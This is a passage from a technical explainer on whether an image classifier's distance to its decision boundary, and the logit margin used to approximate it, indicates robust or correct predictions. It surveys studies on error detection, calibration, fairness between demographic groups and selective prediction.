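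They also tested how well a low logit margin detects non-robust images. One measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen non-robust image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Another is the false alarm rate, the share of robust images flagged when the threshold is high enough to catch 95% of the non-robust ones. The table includes their additional tests on ImageNet and on networks trained for l2 robustness.

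| Networks | Radius | Rank correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 for CIFAR-10 | 8/255, l-infinity | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
| 2 others for CIFAR-10 | 8/255, l-infinity | 0.28 and 0.43 | 0.67 and 0.83 | 83% and 83% |
| 13 for CIFAR-100 | 8/255, l-infinity | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
| 10 for CIFAR-10 | 0.5, l2 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 | 6–22% |
| 5 for ImageNet | 4/255, l-infinity | 0.63–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 25–36% |

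(Their text gives a highest correlation of 0.86, but their table stops at 0.85.)

At a correlation of 0.85, the logit margin puts about 92% of pairs in the right order. This is impressive for a score that takes no extra computation, but it leaves many errors. If 500 of 1,000 images are non-robust and the false alarm rate is 13%, the threshold misses 25 of the non-robust images and wrongly flags 65 robust ones. The score doesn't certify that a prediction is robust. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using it to choose which inputs to search thoroughly or verify formally.

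The score estimates a whole network's robustness more reliably than a single prediction's, because errors on individual images can cancel. Ngnawé and colleagues searched for the boundary on a few hundred random images and chose the logit-margin threshold that best reproduced the share that stayed correct under attack. They then counted how many of the 10,000 test images the network classified correctly with a margin above that threshold. With 300 searched images, the average error of this estimate was below two percentage points for most networks.

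### Where the ranking fails

The two CIFAR-10 networks with weak correlations came from Ding and colleagues (0.28) and Xu and colleagues (0.43). Low robustness doesn't explain these correlations. Xu's network kept an accuracy of 64% under attack, one of the highest in the group, while a CIFAR-100 network with an accuracy of only 19% had a correlation of 0.83. The final layer isn't the main problem either, since using the exact hidden-layer distance raised the correlations only to 0.32 and 0.45.

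Both networks were trained to increase boundary distances directly. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes Xu's method as one of these margin-based techniques. Such training may increase the input distance without increasing the logit margin correspondingly, but two networks are too few to establish this, and Ding's l2 network, with a correlation of 0.66, fits the idea poorly.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency occurs when the layers before the last one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions perpendicular to the boundary. In the example with P, Q and R, this factor is 1 in one direction and 10 in the other, and the ranking fails. To test the idea, they measured how far the representation moves when an image moves to its nearest known class-changing point. This movement correlated with both the boundary distance and the logit margin, as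 their explanation predicts, but a correlation doesn't show that the factor is constant.

For the two weak networks, they trained a small second network to predict boundary distance from the representation. Its output, which they call a pseudo-margin, replaces the logit margin. The training took three steps:

1. Choose 5,000 random training images, keeping 1,000 of them for validation.
2. Estimate the boundary distance of each image with a search.
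3. Train a network with five layers to predict these distances from the representations, by minimising the squared error.

The searches are necessary only once, and each new input then takes one pass through both networks.

| Network | Score | Rank correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| Ding's | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
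| Xu's | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Xu's | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

The representation therefore contains information about boundary distance that the logit margin does not. But both correlations are lower than those of the other 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and half of the robust images in Ding's network still trigger false alarms.

Longer training could also weaken the ranking. When training continues well after a network fits its training data perfectly, the representations of each class tend to converge on a single point, an effect called neural collapse. If they converged completely, all images in a class would have the same logit margin, whatever their boundary distance. Ngnawé and colleagues note that the collapse is never complete in practice, and that the small remaining differences may carry the information about distance.

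### How good are the reference distances?

All these correlations are between the logit margin and distances found by search, which are upper bounds on the true distance. As a check, Ngnawé and colleagues compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated distance above 8/255 with the accuracy under AutoAttack at that radius. On average, the two differed by 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

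This is reassuring, but the check covers only one radius, and AutoAttack itself includes FAB. If the remaining errors are random, they probably make the correlation between logit margin and distance look weaker than it is. But if the search fails more often on images with large logit margins, it overestimates their distances, and the correlation comes out too high. Gradient masking could cause this.

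### Ordinary networks

Ngnawé and colleagues studied only robust models. In an ordinary network, almost every input is close to the boundary, so there are few robust inputs to separate from the rest. The logit margin might still rank these small distances correctly, but we can't tell from this study.

We can't use logit margins to compare an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) trained networks of the same design with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that the adversarially trained ones had smaller logit margins. By this measure the ordinary networks would look more robust, even though adversarial training moves the boundary farther away. The adversarially trained networks also tended to classify images with plain backgrounds confidently, while the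 ordinary networks did so for a more varied set.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) nevertheless assumes a much stronger relationship. It treats boundary distance as proportional to the highest logit for neural networks in general, and supports its analysis with a toy experiment. That proportionality can't hold for every network, because adding 5 to all the logits raises the highest one without moving the boundary.

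The evidence for the logit margin is better when the changes to the input aren't chosen to be as harmful as possible, which is an easier test than a search for the nearest boundary point. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) applied a set of perturbations to images in 84 runs with convolutional networks and transformers. In the convolutional networks, how far the logits moved was almost unrelated to the logit margin (a rank correlation of −0.02), so the images that changed class were mostly those that started with small margins.

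*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to 143 microscope slides of lung cancer. It uses logit margins to identify fragile predictions and gives the slides with those predictions more weight in training. It reports rank correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation between the logit margin and the hidden-layer distance. Both measures come from the same final scores, so these correlations don't test the idea's central claim, which concerns distance in the input space.

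### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker who knows that a system relies on the logit margin could try to design inputs that raise it. Ngnawé and colleagues leave such inputs to future research. They did check the class-changing images that FAB found. In each strongly margin-consistent network, at least 99% of these images had logit margins below the detection threshold, so the system would flag them. But FAB looks for points just across the boundary, where the logit margin is bound to be small.

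An attack can also continue beyond the boundary. Suppose it changes an image by a distance of ε and the network assigns the altered image a new class. The boundary lies somewhere between the two images, so the altered image is at most ε from it, however confidently the network classifies that image. In a perfectly margin-consistent network, the altered image's logit margin could not exceed the threshold for ε.

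*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that a large logit margin means an image is far from the boundary in real networks. It tracked 1,000 adversarial examples while two attacks optimised them. The network's confidence reached almost 100% after a few steps, but the highest logit kept rising. If the logit margin rises with it, an attacker can push an image past a threshold on the margin while keeping it close to the boundary. The experiment didn't measure the logit margin or the boundary distance, so it doesn't show how often this would work on a robust model.

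The developer of a network can manipulate the score more easily. Dividing all the logits for an input by the same positive number doesn't change the predicted class, so the developer can choose a different number for each input and put the logit margins in any order without moving the boundary. For example, dividing P's logits by 4 lowers its logit margin from 2 to 0.5. P then appears less robust than R, although it is still twice as far from the boundary.

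## Does a small distance mean the prediction is untrustworthy?

A small boundary distance means that some small change to the input would flip the prediction. Ordinary noise may still be unlikely to flip it, because noise rarely points straight at the boundary. A small distance also doesn't imply that the prediction is likely to be wrong, because the distance depends only on the classifier and the input, not on the true label.

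For a flat boundary, the flip rate depends on the standard deviation of the noise as well as the boundary distance. At an l2 distance of 0.1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each feature flips the prediction for about one noisy copy in 3.5 million, while a standard deviation of 0.1 flips it for 16% of copies.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separate being easy to flip from being wrong. For any classifier with two classes, they prove that

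½(E₀ + B_r) ≤ E_r ≤ E₀ + B_r.

E₀ is how far the classifier's ordinary error rate exceeds the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. E_r is how far its error rate exceeds that same minimum when an attacker can change each input by up to r. B_r is the share of inputs whose prediction could be flipped by a change of up to r. B_r doesn't depend on the true labels, so a classifier can be as accurate as possible on ordinary inputs (E₀ = 0) and still have many predictions that are easy to flip.

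### When a small distance does signal an error

Suppose one feature separates two equally common classes, and its values follow normal distributions centred at +1 and −1, each with variance 1. The ideal boundary is at 0. For an input x, the ratio of the two probability densities is

exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2) = exp(2x),

so an input at distance d from the boundary belongs to the predicted class with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2d)). This is 55% at a distance of 0.1, 88% at 1 and 98% at 2. A prediction very close to this boundary is little better than a coin toss, because the boundary runs through the region where the classes overlap most evenly.

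The probability that a prediction is correct at a given distance also depends on how spread out the classes are. If each class had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, the probability at distance d would be 1/(1 + e^(−50d)), and an input at a distance of 0.1 would belong to the predicted class 99.3% of the time.

With variance 1, the ideal classifier gets 15.9% of inputs wrong, and 4.8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary. An attacker who can move every input by up to 0.1 raises the error rate to 18.4%. This rise of 2.5 percentage points is only about half of the 4.8% because the classifier already gets almost half of the inputs within 0.1 of the boundary wrong.

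A small distance can also be a reason to withhold a prediction. In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when some score is high enough and leaves the other inputs to a person or another system. If the classifier in the example answers only for the half of its inputs farther from the boundary, its error rate falls from 15.9% to 4.0%. The nearer half has an error rate of 27.7%.

No score calculated from the input could reduce the 4.0% at the same coverage, because those errors come from the overlap between the classes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) proves a limit on how far a selective classifier can fall short of one that always rejects its errors first. The limit is the sum of the unavoidable errors among the accepted inputs, the classifier's error in approximating the true class probabilities, and the loss from ranking inputs in the wrong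 order. In the example, the whole shortfall comes from unavoidable errors.

### Moving the boundary closer without changing a prediction

If we add a second feature, x₂, that is zero for every input in the data, classifiers with the scores f = x₁ and f = x₁ + 10x₂ make the same predictions and the same errors on these inputs. But the weights (1, 10) tilt the boundary and have an l2 length of 10.05, so each input is about 10 times closer to the second classifier's boundary. The distance of the input (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.1, while the probability that its prediction is correct stays at 88%. With the original boundary, a prediction for an input at distance 0.1 had a 55% probability of being correct.

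The nearest point on the tilted boundary is about (0.99, −0.10). Reaching it mostly requires changing x₂ to a value that never occurs in the data, so a search limited to plausible changes, like those used for constrained margins, would still find a distance of 1. If x₂ varied slightly around zero, the tilt could change predictions only for points very close to the original boundary, where |x₁| is at most 10|x₂|.

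The tilt does make the classifier more sensitive to noise in x₂. If a faulty sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both features, the prediction at (1, 0) flips about 16% of the time with the tilted boundary and almost never with the original one. The shorter distance correctly indicates this weakness, even though both boundaries have the same accuracy on the existing data.

The tilt shrinks every distance by the same factor, so the inputs closest to the boundary are still the most likely to be misclassified. This means distances can rank predictions within one model even when they can't be compared between models. A curved boundary that tilts more in some regions than in others could change this ranking.

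*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) found a similar pattern in trained networks. It compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and a reverse version that alters training images to make them easier to classify. The table gives median l-infinity distances, multiplied by 10,000. The AUROC measures how well a short distance identifies wrong predictions.

| Training | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | AUROC |
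|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reverse | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

The median distance for correct predictions varied by a factor of 13 between the networks, but distance detected errors about equally well in all of them. On a larger network, adversarial training raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.926 to 0.955, and reverse training raised it to 0.950. Longer distances don't seem to be the reason for the improvement, since the two methods push the boundary in opposite directions.

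In the networks trained by Mickisch and colleagues, distances shrank even as accuracy improved, although misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. The researchers suggest that the training loss explains both patterns, because it penalises mistakes and so pushes the boundary towards misclassified images. When the boundary passes one of these images, the prediction becomes correct, but the image is still very close to the boundary. Some training images therefore have small distances because the network has only recently learned to classify them correctly. However, the distances of correctly classified images fell by more than these newly correct images could explain.

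### Accuracy and calibration near the boundary

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the predicted class, normally calculated with softmax. The classifier is well calibrated if, for example, predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Qin, Wang and colleagues tested whether calibration depends on boundary distance in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020). They used one network each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and estimated each test image's l2 distance to the decision boundary with the Carlini-Wagner search. They then sorted the images by distance into ten groups of equal size.

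Accuracy and average confidence both rose with distance from the boundary. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, but the gap was generally largest near the boundary and almost disappeared far from it. But on ImageNet, the group closest to the boundary was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suspect that the larger training set reduced overfitting, but they didn't test this explanation.

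They also trained each network five times and compared the predicted probabilities. These varied much more for images near the boundary, so a small distance may also be a sign that the prediction depends on chance differences between training runs.

Qin and colleagues then used distance to improve calibration. They sorted the training images into ten groups by distance and softened the labels, training the network to give the correct class less than 100% confidence. They softened a group's labels further if the network's confidence exceeded its accuracy on validation images at similar distances. This improved calibration more than earlier methods of softening labels did, particularly on images that differed from the training data.

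### Does distance add anything to confidence?

These results don't show that distance adds useful information beyond the confidence. Suppose that predictions with 70% confidence are right 50% of the time and predictions with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, whatever their distance. If most images near the boundary have 70% confidence, that group will look badly overconfident, even though distance doesn't help predict errors once the confidence is known. A test has to check whether, among predictions with the same confidence, those for inputs closer to the boundary are wrong more often.

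Yan and Weng tested distance as a replacement for confidence. They moved each pixel of an image in the direction of the sign of its loss gradient and used bisection to find where the class changed. They also developed Radius Aware Training (RAT), which uses adversarial training on correctly classified training images and the reverse on misclassified ones. The table compares the two scores' AUROC for detecting errors.

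| Network | Training | Confidence | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | RAT | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | RAT | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | RAT | 0.868 | 0.847 |

Distance detected errors better than confidence did on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that caught 95% of the errors, distance wrongly rejected 14% of the correct predictions from the RAT-trained WideResNet, while confidence rejected 34%. On ImageNet, distance rejected 53% and confidence 47%. Yan and Weng's AUROC advantage on ImageNet comes from combining their training with ordinary confidence, not from using distance, although they write that their method outperformed every confidence score on all datasets.

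A more accurate search for the boundary improved error detection only slightly. On the RAT-trained WideResNet, the AUROC was 0.957 with a quick linear estimate, 0.963 with FAB and 0.965 with bisection using projected gradient descent. The quick estimate processed 825 images per second, while FAB processed 18. Error detection depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so even a large overestimate of every distance is harmless if the order stays the same.

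Two studies from 2026 combined confidence with distances measured in the last hidden layer. These distances are between an image's representation and those of other images, so they don't measure how far the input is from the decision boundary. However, the studies show that a score can detect errors by itself without improving error detection when combined with confidence.

Shin and Kim (2026, *A Canary in the Neural Mine*) compared ways of measuring how unusual an image's representation is in ImageNet classifiers. Comparing the representation only with images of the predicted class, instead of all images, improved the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined the distance with confidence. They conclude that confidence already contains most of the information about how well the classes separate.

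Another kind of distance did add information. Shin and Kim removed the 512 directions in which the representations varied most, then measured the distance to the hundredth-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. Confidence combined with this distance ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images. The gains were largest where confidence alone ranked errors poorly. For two versions of the same network, the gains were 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points.

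Adding a distance to a confidence score can also make it worse. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 image's representation to the average for its predicted class. Confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.923, and distance alone had 0.822. Combining both with entropy, a measure of how evenly the predicted probabilities are spread, gave 0.881. The weights came from a logistic regression, which fits error probabilities and doesn't directly optimise the ranking that AUROC measures.

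Gogulapati also looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%, with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee covered 315 candidate rules at once, so even with no errors, a rule had to accept at least 171 calibration images to qualify. With 250 calibration images, neither the distance alone nor the three-part combination produced a rule that qualified. With 1,000 calibration images, entropy alone accepted 84.8% of test images and the combination 80.6%. The experiment covered one network, trained once on one dataset, so it isn't strong evidence about distances in general.

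None of these three studies combined confidence with boundary distance in the input space. Boundary distance can clearly help detect errors on some networks, but it is still unknown whether adding it to confidence improves detection enough to justify searching for the boundary.

### Differences between groups of people

A classifier can be equally accurate for two groups while its boundary lies closer to one of them. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two boundaries that both classify every point correctly. With the first, 70% of the points in one group lie within a chosen distance τ of the boundary, compared with 30% in the other group. With the second, 30% of the points in each group do.

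Using τ as a threshold for human review would send 70% of one group's correct predictions to review and 30% of the other's, because the boundary is uneven. Treating a small distance as a sign of error would burden one group more, even though the model is equally accurate for both.

Nanda and colleagues looked for such differences in networks that predict a person's age group from a photograph, a task they describe as flawed. They estimated distances with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner search, and calculated certified radii with randomized smoothing. According to the certified radii, photographs labelled "Black" tended to be less robust in all the networks, and those labelled "Asian" more robust. Some age groups were more robust in one network and less robust in another, so both the data and the model seem to matter.

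They checked these methods on a linear model, for which they could calculate exact distances. Across five datasets and 151 groups, each search correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the others in 125 cases (83%). Randomized smoothing did so in 101 cases (67%), which is less surprising because its radii belong to a different, smoothed classifier. Their score also counts misclassified images as having no robustness, so part of a group's disadvantage may come from lower accuracy instead of a closer boundary.

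A difference in boundary distances between groups can only suggest that ordinary disturbances affect those groups differently, so this needs to be tested directly. Dooley (2022), in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, ran commercial face detectors on photographs with simulated natural corruptions. The detectors made more errors for people who were older, darker-skinned or masculine-presenting, and for people in dim light.

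### Why a large distance doesn't prove a prediction correct

A prediction can be stable because the classifier ignores something important. The lender's rule discussed earlier uses only income and years in the job, so an applicant could take on any amount of debt without changing the decision, even if the debt made repayment impossible.

The same problem can occur with images. Suppose erasing ten white pixels from a handwritten 7 makes it a 1 to any human reader. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this change has an l2 length of √10, or about 3.2. If the original image's boundary distance is 4, the classifier must predict the same class for both images, so at least one prediction is wrong. In general, if an input's boundary distance is greater than its distance to an input with a different true class, the classifier gets at least one of the two wrong. Making predictions constant over a larger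 radius is therefore an improvement only if the true class is also constant over that radius.

Inputs unlike the training data can also be far from any boundary. In the example with two normal distributions, an input of 50 is 50 units from the boundary, and the formula gives the predicted class a probability of almost 1. But the input is also 49 standard deviations from the nearer class centre, so a broken sensor is a much better explanation than either class.

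Neural networks can behave the same way. In the two-unit ReLU network from the discussion of verifiers, the l-infinity distance to the boundary is 1 from the origin but 51.5 from the point (−100, 0). If all the training data lay near the origin, nothing in the data would justify the greater robustness at (−100, 0). Both units are inactive there, and the network predicts the same class over a large region.

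Sometimes none of the classes a classifier can choose from is correct. A classifier whose only classes are dog and horse will misclassify every photograph of a cat, including those far from the boundary. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) distinguish such errors from errors on familiar inputs and errors on inputs from a changed source, and argue that a system should try to reject all three kinds together. They propose scores based on logit margins, and report that these were more reliable than scores based on softmax probabilities, even under moderate changes in the data.

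### How to read one distance

A boundary distance is easier to interpret when we compare it with the disturbance we expect. For example, resizing an image often produces fractional pixel values, and rounding them to whole numbers moves each by at most half a step. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, the rounding error has an l2 length of at most 0.11, so a certified radius above 0.11 guarantees that rounding won't change the prediction. A boundary distance of 0.1 gives no such guarantee, but if the boundary is flat, rounding would typically move the image only about 0.001 towards it, so the class would be very unlikely to change.

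If we can simulate the disturbance, it is better to test its effect on the prediction directly. If we disturb 1,000 copies of the input independently and none changes class, we can be 95% confident that the disturbance changes the class less than 0.3% of the time. The distance to the boundary is more useful when someone might choose the change deliberately, or when we know how large a disturbance could be but not its direction.

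To judge whether the prediction is likely to be correct, we need to compare its distance with those of labelled inputs that the model wasn't trained on, measured with the same norm and search method. Suppose we have 1,000 labelled inputs, the new input's distance falls within the range of the 100 smallest, and the model was right on 60 of those 100. The new prediction then has about a 60% chance of being correct, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, provided that the new input comes from the same source as the labelled ones. If the model is equally accurate at every distance among labelled inputs with similar confidence scores, the confidence score alone is enough.
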